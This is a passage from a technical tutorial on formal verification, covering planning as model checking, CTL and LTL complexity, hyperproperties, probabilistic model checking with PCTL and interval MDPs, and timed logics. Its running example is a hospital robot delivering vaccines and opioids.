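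Nau shows how to compute a strong plan on a small graph. A robot starts at location 1 and has to reach location 4. It can drive directly from 1 to 4, but the attempt may leave it at 1. It can also drive from 1 to 2, and then from 2 towards 3, which may bring it to either 3 or 5. Driving to 4 from either 3 or 5 always succeeds.

As in De Giacomo and Vardi's games, the algorithm builds a set of solved states backward from the goal. It adds a state s when, for some action a, every state in γ(s, a) is already in the set.

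| Round | Already solved | Added | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 and 5 | drive to 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | drive towards 3 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | drive to 2 | 2 |

After round 3 the set contains the starting state, and the actions in the table form a strong plan. The set can only grow and there are finitely many states, so the algorithm always stops. If a round adds nothing (a *fixpoint*) and the starting state is still not in the set, no strong plan exists.

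To find a weak plan, the algorithm only needs one of an action's outcomes to be in the set. It then adds location 1 in the first round, because driving straight to 4 may work. That policy is also strong cyclic, because a robot still at location 1 can try again. To find strong cyclic plans in general, Nau's algorithm starts with every possible action in every state. It then repeatedly removes actions that may lead to a state with no remaining action, and states from which the goal can no longer be reached.

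Cimatti and colleagues proved that their algorithms for all three kinds are correct and complete, and implemented them in a planner called MBP. *Planning as Model Checking* (Giunchiglia and Traverso, 2000) is an introduction to the general approach, in which the planner treats the planning problem as a state graph and explores it with a model checker's algorithms. The approach also extends to robots that can't observe what happened. For this case, Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, look for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever the outcomes.

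The dock rule as written requires only a weak plan for getting home. EF docked is true if some path leads to the dock, even if that path depends on a porter happening to hold the fire door open, because E does not distinguish the robot's choices from other people's. A hospital that wants the robot to be able to get home whatever anyone else does should require a strong plan for reaching the dock from every reachable state. Alternating-time temporal logic, an extension of CTL, has quantifiers for what an agent can ensure.

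Engineers also run model checkers on planning models before any plan exists, to find out whether a planner could produce an unsafe one. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, warn that the counterexample may be a sequence no planner would return. In their model of a microwave oven, pressing start with the door open leads to an error state, but that sequence doesn't heat anything, and the plan that does heat the food closes the door first. A designer who "fixes" the model may rule out useful plans. Shrinah and Eder therefore search only for sequences that both violate the safety property p and reach the goal g, by checking

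¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

in a model that stops at the goal. The result then covers only one goal and one starting state, and it assumes a planner that never adds unnecessary actions.

### The cost of checking, and the growth of the state space

A CTL model checker labels each state with the subformulas that are true in it, starting with the shortest. For the dock rule, it first marks the dock states and works backward along the arrows to mark every state that can reach one. The unmarked states are traps. It then works backward from the traps, and the dock rule is true in exactly those states that cannot reach a trap. With the one-way door, the ward is a trap and the dock leads to it, so the rule fails in both states.

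Each subformula takes one pass over the graph, so the running time is proportional to

length of the formula × (number of states + number of arrows).

The time to check an LTL formula is also linear in the size of the model, but with the known algorithms it grows exponentially with the length of the formula. These algorithms translate the negated formula into an automaton, combine it with the model and search for a trace that both allow. A CTL formula with ten subformulas needs about ten passes over the model, while the automaton for an LTL formula with ten subformulas may have around 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the algorithm may have to pair each of them with every state of the model. Checking CTL\* takes about as much computation as checking LTL.

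This difference matters less than it seems to, because requirements are usually short and models are large. The number of states multiplies with every component. One vaccine robot has at most 24 states, five have at most 24⁵, or about 8 million, and ten have at most about 63 trillion. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of robots. In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla recommended their method for systems of up to a few thousand states.

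*Symbolic* model checking represents sets of states as formulas instead of listing the states one by one. A formula such as "open and not badged" stands for every state that fits it, and binary decision diagrams store such formulas compactly. To compute EF φ, the algorithm starts with the set of states where φ is true and repeatedly adds all the set's predecessors in one operation, until nothing changes. Clarke, Grumberg and Long report in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the size of the systems model checkers could handle increased dramatically about ten years after model checking began. By 1990 symbolic methods could handle models with more than 10²⁰ states.

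The diagrams work well when the sets they represent have a regular structure, but not every problem has one, and the diagrams can become exponentially large. Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Roveri (1998), in *Abstraction in Planning via Model Checking*, also found that planning domains can still be too large for the method, and proposed simplifying the domain first.

### Comparing executions

*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) lists properties that the specification language TLA+ cannot express. A TLA+ property must be true of every execution taken individually, so most of the list also applies to LTL. CTL can express only some of the listed properties.

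| Kind of property | Example from Wayne | In CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A game is winnable. | EF won |
| Conditional reachability | P is reachable from any state where Q is true. | AG(Q → EF P) |
| Comparison of executions (hyperproperty) | Energy-saving mode never uses more power than normal mode for the same actions. | no |
| Statistics | The 95th-percentile response time is 5 ms. | no |
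| Shape of the whole state space | There is only one path from X to Y. | no |

Wayne explained in *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023) that users of single-trace tools can test simple reachability with the same negation trick used in synthesis. But testing two states for reachability takes two separate runs, and the trick does not extend easily to testing whether a state satisfying P is reachable from every starting state. CTL expresses that property as EF P, checked in each starting state. CTL cannot count paths, because copying a state with its labels and arrows creates new paths without changing the truth of any CTL formula.

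Information leaks are the most important hyperproperties for security. Suppose the hospital also uses its robot to deliver opioids, and nobody in the corridor should be able to tell when it is carrying them. If the robot takes the back corridor only when it has opioids on board, anyone who knows this can tell. No single trace shows the leak, since the back corridor is an acceptable route. To find it, one has to compare two deliveries that look the same at the start.

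Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for such rules. It gives traces names, so that a formula can refer to several at once:

∀π ∀π′ (order_π ↔ order_π′) → G(back_π ↔ back_π′).

In words, whenever two traces π and π′ start with the same public order, the robot is in the back corridor at the same steps in both.

CTL and CTL\* also have quantifiers over paths, but Clarkson and colleagues show why these don't let a formula compare paths. In a formula of the form A A φ, the path introduced by the inner quantifier replaces the one introduced by the outer quantifier, so φ is still about a single path.

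One workaround is *self-composition*, in which the engineer runs two copies of the model side by side and treats each pair of executions as one trace. The corridor rule then becomes an ordinary *always* formula, but pairing the copies squares the number of states. Wayne notes in the newsletter Computer Things that a model with a million states has a trillion pairs. Clarkson and colleagues doubt that self-composition can handle rules that mix "for all" with "there exists". An example is the rule that for every delivery there is a possible delivery without opioids that looks the same from the corridor.

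HyperLTL can state that rule, but checking it can be computationally demanding. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reports that when all the quantifiers are of one kind, the memory needed for checking grows only logarithmically with the size of the model. With one switch between "for all" and "there exists", the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and each further switch adds another exponential. The 2014 prototype took about ten seconds on models of up to ten states.

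A formula can also miss a leak because the labelling omits something an observer can see. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts down from a secret number to zero. The program satisfies a rule like the corridor rule, but anyone who times it can estimate the number.

CTL cannot express statistical requirements because its quantifiers can only distinguish between all paths, some paths and none. For example, EF docked is true even if the robot can reach its dock only through a one-in-a-million accident.

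## Rules with probabilities

The rule that a wrong badge acceptance must be rare needs a logic that can express probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) keeps the structure of CTL but replaces "on all paths" and "on at least one path" with a bound on probability, such as "with probability at most 0.02". The first version, published in 1994, was for systems whose behavior depends on chance alone. Algorithms for systems that also involve choices followed a year later.

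### Chance and choice

A *Markov chain* is a state graph with a probability on each arrow. The probabilities on the arrows out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities on its arrows.

Suppose the vaccine robot's card reader runs in a fast mode. With probability 0.90, a scan gives the right result, either accepting a nurse's card or refusing someone else's. With probability 0.08, it gives no reading and the robot scans again. With probability 0.02, it accepts a card it should have refused. The chain has three states, *scanning*, *right* and *wrong*, and once it reaches *right* or *wrong* it stays there.

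A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choices by letting the agent pick an action in each state. The action determines the probabilities of the next states. Here the reader also has a slow mode, and the robot chooses a mode before each scan.

| Mode | Right result | No reading | Wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

An MDP alone doesn't determine how likely a wrong acceptance is, because that depends on the modes the robot picks. Fixing a policy removes these choices and leaves a Markov chain. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) also uses choices to represent an environment whose behaviour is unknown and details the modeller has left open. When the choices represent the environment, a requirement that holds under every policy holds whatever the environment does.

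### PCTL

PCTL has formulas about states (φ) and formulas about paths (ψ):

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | P⋈q[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ₁ U≤k φ₂ | φ₁ U φ₂

The symbol ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, and q is a number from 0 to 1. In a Markov chain, P≤q[ψ] is true in a state if the paths from that state that satisfy ψ have total probability at most q. The *bounded until*, φ₁ U≤k φ₂, requires φ₂ to come true within k steps of the model (not seconds) and φ₁ to hold until then. F φ is again short for true U φ, and P≥q[G φ] means the same as P≤1−q[F ¬φ].

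If the hospital decides that "rare" means 2%, the rare-error rule is

P≤0.02[F wrong].

In an MDP, the bound must hold under every policy. An upper bound therefore applies to the maximum probability over all policies, and a lower bound to the minimum. To state that some policy keeps the probability of a wrong acceptance to 2% or less, one must negate the claim that every policy exceeds 2%: ¬P>0.02[F wrong].

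The dock rule can now exclude ways home that depend on a freak accident:

P≥1[G ¬P<0.99[F docked]].

In words, the robot is always in a state from which some policy gets it home with probability at least 0.99. The outer P applies to every policy. The inner P is negated, so it requires only that at least one policy reach that probability.

### Computing the probabilities

Let x be the probability that the robot, scanning in fast mode, ends in *wrong*. Either the first scan is a wrong acceptance, or it gives no reading and the robot is back where it started:

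x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217.

The rule P≤0.02[F wrong] fails, even though P≤0.02[X wrong], which applies the same limit to a single scan, is true. In the slow mode, x = 0.005/0.955 ≈ 0.0052. A larger chain has one such equation per state. A state's value is 1 if it is a target, 0 if it cannot reach a target, and otherwise the average of the next states' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each.

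In an MDP, each state's value is the largest or smallest of these averages over its available actions. Forejt and colleagues note that for reaching a target there is always a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, with no memory and no randomness. The badge reader has two such policies, always fast and always slow, so the maximum probability of reaching wrong over all policies is 0.0217 and the minimum is 0.0052. P≤0.02[F wrong] is therefore false in the MDP, and ¬P>0.02[F wrong] is true. If anyone on the ward can switch the mode, the hospital needs the first formula. If the hospital is still designing the policy, it needs the second, which shows that a good enough policy exists.

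*Linear programming* finds these values exactly. For the maximum, one looks for the smallest x that satisfies both

x ≥ 0.02 + 0.08x and x ≥ 0.005 + 0.045x.

The first inequality requires x to be at least 0.0217 and the second at least 0.0052, so the answer is 0.0217, the smallest x that satisfies both. For the minimum, we reverse both inequalities and look for the largest x that satisfies them.

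Linear programs become too large for many realistic models, so most tools use *value iteration*, which starts with x = 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. For the maximum, the first three values are 0.02, 0.0216 and 0.021728, and later values approach 0.0217391… from below. The first three values are also the maximum probabilities of a wrong acceptance within one, two and three scans, so the same procedure handles the bounded until.

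If the robot may also wait before it scans, waiting adds the equation x = x. Every number satisfies this equation, so the algorithm must take the least solution when computing the maximum. The minimum drops to 0 because a robot that waits forever never accepts a wrong card. A preliminary search of the graph finds such cases without arithmetic.

Tools usually stop iterating when the values hardly change from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee that the values are close to the true answer. In one of Forejt and colleagues' examples, the true probability is 0.75. The algorithm stops once the change falls below 0.001 and returns 0.74849, which is off by 0.0015. Newer variants such as *interval iteration* approach the true answer from both above and below.

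The running time depends on the structure of the model as much as on its size. In Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, value iteration took 638 seconds and 90,861 rounds on a model with 166,016 states, but 0.25 seconds and 59 rounds on one with about 1.5 million. In theory, the time to check a PCTL formula is polynomial in the size of the model. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) shows that deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is highly undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in general whether a hospital's PCTL rules contradict each other.

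The best-known tools are the model checkers PRISM and Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the current workflow on First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A user writes the model in Python or in PRISM's language and types a query such as Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"] to compute the maximum probability that the players win, instead of testing a bound. For the full game, which has about 22,500 states, this probability is 0.63. Storm can also return the policy that achieves it, which the user can then test against other goals. The policy that maximizes the chance of winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, whereas a policy chosen to collect the cherries reaches 0.91.

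### Probability one and every path

The fast reader could in principle keep failing to read a card forever. The model contains the endless path *scanning, scanning, scanning, …*, so the CTL formula AF (right ∨ wrong) is false. But the probability of n blank readings in a row is 0.08ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so P≥1[F (right ∨ wrong)] is true.

A strong cyclic plan relies on the assumption that executions are fair. In a finite Markov chain, unfair executions have probability zero, so fairness doesn't have to be assumed separately. The model instead assumes that each new scan has a 92% chance of giving a result, whatever happened before. That assumption is wrong if the scanner's lens is cracked, because the second scan will fail for the same reason as the first.

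Whether the probability of reaching a target is exactly 1 depends only on which arrows exist, as long as the probabilities on them are above zero. The result would be the same if the chance of a blank reading were 0.8.

### Bounds on cost

Model checkers can also check a bound on the expected value of a quantity such as time, energy or money. Suppose a fast scan takes one second and a slow scan takes three. The expected time t to get a result in fast mode satisfies t = 1 + 0.08t, so t is about 1.09 seconds. In slow mode, the expected time is about 3.14 seconds.

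A limit on expected cost and a limit on probability can rank two risks in opposite orders. A 2% chance of losing €100 has an expected cost of €2, and a 0.01% chance of losing €1 million has an expected cost of €100. A rule that limits the probability of any loss to 1% forbids the first risk and allows the second, while a rule that limits the expected cost to €5 does the reverse. Expected cost is also infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the target, because by convention a path that never reaches it has infinite cost.

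The two kinds of bound can appear in a single query. If the hospital wants the shortest expected scanning time with at most a 1% risk of wrong acceptance, the best policy is to choose the mode at random, with fast mode used for about 29% of visitors and slow mode for the rest. The expected time is then 2.55 seconds. The 1% is an average over all visitors, and the risk for each visitor scanned in fast mode is still 2.2%.

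### One scan, one visit, one working life

A probability means little until one knows what period it covers. The table assumes that visits are independent.

| Chance of at least one wrong acceptance | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| In one scan | 2% | 0.5% |
| In one visit, with retries | 2.2% | 0.52% |
| In 100 visits | 89% | 41% |
| In 1,000 visits | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

A reader that seems reliable on each visit will almost certainly let someone in wrongly within a year or so of ordinary use. Keeping the risk of each visit below 0.001% is enough to keep the risk over 1,000 visits below 1%. This holds even if the visits are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

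If the model lets the robot work for ever, every positive risk per visit adds up to certainty, and P≤0.02[F wrong] is false for any reader that ever makes a mistake. A rule about single visits has to say where a visit starts and ends:

P≥1[G(start → P≤0.03[¬right U wrong])].

Here "start" is true when a new visit begins, and the inner formula limits the probability that the visit ends in a wrong acceptance rather than a correct result. The fast mode satisfies this limit, with a 0.0217 probability of wrong acceptance on each visit.

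### Probabilities of LTL formulas, and policies with memory

PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P. Suppose that after a wrong acceptance, a second check keeps the drawer shut in 60% of cases, and the hospital wants at most a 1% chance that a wrong acceptance happens and the drawer then opens. This is a bound on the probability of an LTL formula:

P≤0.01[F(wrong ∧ F open)].

In fast mode the probability is 0.0217 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0087, so the rule holds. In PCTL, the inner F needs its own P and bound. If the inner part is P≥0.5[F open], it is false after a wrong acceptance, because the drawer then opens with probability only 0.4. The outer probability is therefore zero, and the whole formula holds. If the inner part is P≥0.3[F open], it is true after a wrong acceptance, so the outer probability is 0.0217 and the whole formula fails. Neither formula checks the combined probability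 of 0.0087. In an MDP, each P also ranges over the policies separately, so the outer and inner parts may refer to different policies.

To compute the probability that an LTL formula holds, a model checker combines the model with a deterministic automaton for the formula. The automaton has to be deterministic so that each path of the model corresponds to exactly one path of the combination, with the same probability. For a safety property, the model checker then computes the probability that the automaton reaches its violated state. Forejt and colleagues give an example similar to the badge rule, in which a system must give a warning before it shuts down. When the system detects a fault, it warns first with probability 0.8 and shuts down without warning with probability 0.2, so the rule holds with probability 0.8.

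For properties with a liveness part, the algorithm looks for *end components*, which are groups of states where the agent can stay forever and can always get from any state in the group to any other. If visiting every state in such a group infinitely often satisfies the formula, the algorithm treats the group as a target. The problem then reduces to reaching a target, as in PCTL, although the deterministic automaton can again be very large.

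Policies for LTL goals may need memory. Suppose the state records only the robot's location, and the robot starts at its dock with the goal F ward ∧ F G docked, which requires it to visit the ward at some point and eventually stay at the dock for good. A memoryless policy must treat every moment at the dock alike. If it never leaves the dock, the robot never visits the ward. If it leaves with some positive probability each time, the robot almost surely never stays at the dock for good. Every memoryless policy therefore succeeds with probability 0, while a policy that remembers whether the robot has visited the ward can succeed with probability 1. The automaton's state supplies this memory by recording which parts of the goal are done. A policy for a bounded goal may also need to track the time left, since it may be worth trying an unreliable door with one step left but not with plenty of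 time.

The probabilities depend on what a policy can observe as well as what it remembers. The badge-reader model has separate states for right and wrong results, and a policy may react to the difference. The minimum probability that the drawer opens after a wrong acceptance is therefore zero, because some policy keeps the drawer shut exactly when the acceptance was wrong. No real robot can follow that policy, since a robot that knew the acceptance was wrong would not have accepted the card. A *partially observable* MDP excludes such policies by requiring a policy to act the same way in states that look the same to the agent. However, the general problem then becomes undecidable, and tools can only compute bounds on the answer. Volk and colleagues computed tight bounds for a version of their game in which someone secretly removes fruit before play begins. The winning probability is 0.666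 for players who can see the trees and 0.660 for players who can't.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows whether the reader fails 2% or 3% of the time. This is a problem because, according to Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), verification results depend strongly on how accurate the Markov model is, especially its transition probabilities. Their paper, *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, uses what engineers know about the behaviour of the whole system to find plausible values for the individual transitions.

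Another approach is to compute with ranges of probabilities. An *interval MDP* gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Interval MDPs are a type of *robust MDP*, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes as a game between the agent and an adversary called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature picks the worst probabilities that the bounds allow. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (2014) gives PCTL a matching interpretation, in which a formula's probability bound must hold for every policy and every permitted choice of transition probabilities.

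Suppose the hospital knows only these ranges for the fast mode:

| Outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound | Nature's worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| No reading | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Right result | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

To find the worst choice, the algorithm first assigns every outcome its lower bound, which leaves 0.08 of the probability to distribute after the first 0.92. It adds as much as possible to the most harmful outcome, wrong acceptances, which can take 0.02. The remaining 0.06 goes to the next worst, blank readings. The worst-case risk per visit is then 0.03/(1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.034. The same calculation in the opposite order gives a best case of about 0.011, so the hospital can't tell whether the fast mode meets its 2% limit. If the slow mode's risk of wrong acceptance is at most 0.01 per scan and its chance of a blank reading is at most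 0.06, its worst case is 0.01/0.94 ≈ 0.011, and it passes despite the uncertainty.

Small errors in a model's probabilities can build up over many steps. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die in First Orchard with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best chance of winning was 0.63 with a fair die. It fell to 0.43 with the least favorable probabilities in that range and rose to 0.80 with the most favorable. They found that the change in the die mattered far more than the players' strategy.

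Intervals can also be too pessimistic, because each distribution can vary independently of the others. If dirt on the lens causes errors in both modes, the two error rates should rise and fall together, but an interval MDP allows any combination. Some models can express such links, but Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating a fixed policy in them is NP-hard in general. An intermediate option is a *multi-environment* MDP, a short list of complete models, such as one for a clean lens and one for a dirty lens. The agent doesn't know which model is true, so to act well it may have to remember what has happened and infer the model from that.

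Whether an interval includes zero makes a large difference. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Nature can then change the numbers but not the graph, so the automata that work for ordinary MDPs still work. If a lower bound is zero, nature can remove the transition. For the badge reader, it could remove every result and leave blank readings forever, so P≥1[F (right ∨ wrong)] would no longer hold. Checking LTL rules on such a model is a genuine game against nature, and it needs automata whose choices can be resolved from the past alone.

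Bahmani and colleagues also derive guarantees for intervals learned from samples. Such a guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, there could be 95% confidence that the risk per visit is at most 3.4%, where the 95% refers to the data and the 3.4% to the reader. Neither probability accounts for outcomes missing from the model, such as the reader accepting every card when its battery is low.

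### Thresholds for catastrophes

Suppose the robot also carries opioids, and the label "fatal" marks states in which someone has died of an overdose after a wrong acceptance. Under a general 2% limit on errors, such a death counts the same as a missing box of plasters, so "fatal" needs its own threshold.

The natural first choice for the probability bound is zero. P≤0[F fatal] holds in a finite model only if no policy can ever reach a fatal state, so checking it requires only the model's graph, not the probabilities. If the model accurately includes the reader's errors, the formula probably fails for every robot that carries opioids, and the only way to satisfy it is to leave the opioids in the pharmacy. It is also easy to satisfy the formula by mistake, by omitting the transition that leads to the death.

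A small positive threshold should be set for a stated period and number of robots. If 1,000 robots each make 10,000 deliveries, the probability of a death per delivery must be below about one in a billion to keep the total risk of any death below 1%. A solver that stops when its values change by less than 10⁻⁶ is too imprecise to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from zero, so the calculation should use exact arithmetic or a method that guarantees a bound on the relative error.

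Doubt about the model matters more. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model misses something important, and that the risk of a death is then 1% per delivery. That possibility alone contributes 10⁻⁵ to the total risk, ten thousand times the limit. A computed risk of 10⁻⁹ is therefore good evidence that the known causes of a death are well controlled, but poor evidence that the total risk is near 10⁻⁹.

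A limit that applies only at the start also allows the robot to enter, on rare occasions, a situation in which a death is nearly certain. It is tempting to apply the limit everywhere:

P≥1[G P≤0.001[F fatal]].

But a fatal state satisfies F fatal with probability 1, so it breaks the inner bound, and the formula is true only if no fatal state is reachable. It is the zero threshold again. A weaker rule limits the risk of the next step in states where nobody has died yet:

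P≥1[G(¬fatal → P≤0.001[X fatal])].

This keeps any single step from being very dangerous but doesn't limit the total risk, so the hospital also needs a limit for the whole period.

Finally, a threshold doesn't distinguish between policies that meet it. Policies with risks of 0.9 and 0.01 in a billion both meet a limit of one in a billion, and a planner that minimises delivery time within the limit will pick the riskier one if it is one second faster. If the hospital cares about the difference, it can ask for the policy with the smallest risk of a death among those that deliver on time, or include deaths in the expected cost. For the second option, the hospital must decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

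## Rules with deadlines and durations

The 30-second rule limits how long the vaccine drawer may stay open, so checking it takes a trace with times in it. In 1990 Ron Koymans introduced metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL. (How warm the drawer gets during the same opening is a matter for signal temporal logic.)

### Timestamps and intervals

A timed trace is a sequence of events with timestamps that never decrease. Ouaknine and Worrell define the main operator on such a trace in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ is true at position i if φ₂ is true at some position j ≥ i whose timestamp is between a and b time units after position i's, and φ₁ is true at every position from i up to but not including j. As in LTL, F[a,b] φ is short for true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ is short for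 ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. An operator without an interval has no time limit.

The 30-second rule is

G(open → F[0,30] closed),

where "open" marks the event of the drawer opening and "closed" the event of it closing. Here is Plan A with times:

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | arrives at ward |
| 9.5 | badged |
| 12.0 | open |
| 35.0 | delivered |
| 42.0 | closed |

The drawer closes exactly 30.0 seconds after it opens. The interval [0,30] includes its endpoint, so the trace passes. If the drawer's motor reacts 0.2 seconds late, the drawer closes at time 42.2, which is 30.2 seconds after it opens, and the trace fails. The events occur in the same order in both cases, so no LTL formula over these events can distinguish them.

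MTL can also set minimum times. For example, G(closed → G[0,60] ¬open) requires the drawer to stay closed for at least a minute so that it can cool down.

### How a deadline creates a safety property

The 30-second rule is a safety property because it has a deadline. If the drawer opens at 12.0 seconds and an event occurs at 42.1 with no closing before it, the rule has been violated, whatever happens later.

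This argument assumes that time in a trace eventually passes every deadline. Suppose that after the drawer opens at 12.0, the robot logs sensor readings at 27.0, 34.5, 38.25 and so on, each time halving the time left until 42.0. This infinite trace never reaches 42.0 and the drawer never closes, so it violates the rule. Yet after any finite part of the trace, the drawer could still close in time. Ouaknine and Worrell (2008), in *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic*, point out that a deadline gives a safety property only if one excludes such *Zeno* traces, in which infinitely many events happen in a finite time. A carelessly written model can allow Zeno traces even though no real robot produces them.

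If the robot crashes at 40.0 and logs nothing more, its log will contain no event from after the deadline. A program that watches for violations therefore needs its own clock to detect that the deadline has passed.

### Events or continuous time

MTL has two common readings. The one above evaluates formulas only at events, while the other evaluates them at every moment in continuous time, including moments when nothing happens.

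The difference matters if an engineer splits the 30 seconds into two stages:

G(open → F[0,10] F[0,20] closed).

In continuous time, this means the same as the original rule, and the trace in the table passes because at 22.0, ten seconds after the drawer opens, the closing is exactly 20 seconds away. The trace fails in the event-based reading because the only event from 12.0 to 22.0 is the opening itself, which is 30 seconds before the closing. If the robot happened to log a battery reading at 22.0, the trace would pass.

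D'Souza and Prabhakar (2005), in *On the expressiveness of MTL in the pointwise and continuous semantics*, proved that the event-based reading is strictly less expressive on finite traces. But Foughali (2026), in *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic*, points out that their proof assumes no two events share a timestamp. Without that assumption, each reading can express something the other cannot. This also overturns a twenty-year-old result about infinite traces.

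The continuous reading loses the order of simultaneous events. Suppose a log records whole seconds, and both "badged" and "open" have the timestamp 12. The event-based formula F(badged ∧ X[0,0] open) is true if the badge comes immediately before the opening and false if the order is reversed. No MTL formula in the continuous reading can distinguish the two orders, so none can check the badge rule. Foughali proposes a mixed semantics that includes both readings.

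### Timed automata

Checking every trace of a system requires a model that includes time. The standard choice is the *timed automaton*, whose theory Rajeev Alur and David Dill published in 1994. It is a finite graph of locations connected by arrows, with a set of *clocks* that all run at the same speed. An arrow can have a condition on the clocks and can reset some of them to zero. In many tools, a location can also have a time limit by which the system must leave it.

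Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the drawer must be closed within 45 seconds of the badge. Clock y measures the time since the badge, and clock x measures the time since the drawer opened.

| Location | How the system leaves it | Time limit | Clock reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | a nurse badges in | none | y |
| badged | the robot opens the drawer | y ≤ 20 | x |
| open | the drawer closes | x ≤ 30 | none |

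The question is whether the drawer can still be open when y is above 45. When the drawer opens, x is 0 and y is anywhere from 0 to 20. From then on both clocks advance together, so y − x stays the same. The possible clock values while the drawer is open are therefore

0 ≤ x ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 20.

The 30-second rule allows the robot to wait 20 seconds after the badge and then keep the drawer open for 30. In that case x = 30 and y = 50, which breaks the new rule. If the robot must also open the drawer within 15 seconds of the badge, y − x is at most 15, so y is at most 45 and both rules hold.

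### Making infinitely many clock values finite

A clock can take infinitely many values, so a model checker can't check them one by one. Alur and Dill grouped them into finitely many *regions*. Two settings of the clocks are in the same region if they have the same whole-number part for each clock, the same clocks exactly at a whole number, and the same order of fractional parts. Once a clock exceeds the largest constant in the model, its exact value no longer matters.

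For example, (x = 3.2, y = 18.7) and (x = 3.4, y = 18.9) are in the same region. In both, y reaches its next whole number before x does. As long as all constants are whole numbers, the system can take the same arrows in the same order from either setting. The setting (x = 3.7, y = 18.2) is in a different region because x reaches its next whole number first.

With two clocks and a largest constant of 45, there are 12,514 regions for each location. Measuring time in tenths of a second, so that a delay of 0.2 seconds becomes a whole number, raises the count to about 1.2 million. The count also grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Tools such as UPPAAL therefore work with *zones*, which are sets of clock values defined by limits on clocks and on differences between clocks. The two inequalities above define a single zone that covers the whole time the drawer is open.

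In TCTL, the timed version of CTL, the 30-second rule is AG(open → AF≤30 closed), where "open" and "closed" now describe states. With a time limit, the dock rule becomes AG EF≤120 docked, which requires that the robot can always get back to its dock within two minutes. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) reports that checking a TCTL formula on a timed automaton is PSPACE-complete in both readings of time.

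UPPAAL's query language is based on TCTL, but Bouyer and colleagues note that basically all the properties it can express reduce to reachability. The 45-second rule fits well, since it becomes "in every reachable state, if the drawer is open then y ≤ 45". The timed dock rule does not fit, because it puts one path quantifier inside another, which UPPAAL does not allow.

Time limits on locations can also hide a failure. Suppose the model includes a jammed motor but keeps the limit x ≤ 30 on *open*. When x reaches 30, the system must leave, but it has no arrow to take, so time in the model stops. No reachable state has x above 30, so the 30-second rule passes despite the jammed motor. Engineers should therefore also check that the model never gets stuck.

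### Why exact instants cause trouble

MTL allows intervals that contain a single instant, as in "exactly one second later". In continuous time, this makes model checking undecidable.

The formula G(p ↔ F[1,1] p) requires the pattern of p in each second to repeat exactly in the next. Because one second can contain any finite number of events, the pattern can encode the entire memory of a computer, however large. Similar formulas can describe a computation with one memory snapshot per second, each a copy of the previous one except for the change made by a single step. An algorithm that could decide whether such formulas have a satisfying trace could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

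*Metric interval temporal logic* (MITL) forbids intervals that contain only one instant, such as the one in F[1,1] p. It allows F[1,2] p, which can't be used to make exact copies because each p may recur anywhere in a one-second window. Each p makes F[1,2] p true for a full second, so the formula's truth value can change only a few times per second, and a fixed number of clocks can track it. The truth value of F[1,1] p, by contrast, can change as often as p itself. In 1996 Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger showed how to translate every MITL formula into a timed automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula.

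The event-based reading weakens the copying trick. A formula can require every event to have a copy one second later, but it can't rule out extra events that have no original, because formulas are never evaluated at moments when nothing happened. Formulas can therefore describe only computers whose memory may gain spurious symbols. Ouaknine and Worrell used this to prove that MTL is decidable on finite traces, contrary to several published claims. On infinite traces, a formula can also require something to happen infinitely often, and MTL becomes undecidable again.

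The table covers versions without past-time operators. In *Safety MTL*, formulas are written with negation applied only to atomic propositions, and every *until* and *eventually* must have a bounded interval.

| Logic | Reading and traces | Model checking | Does any trace satisfy the formula? |
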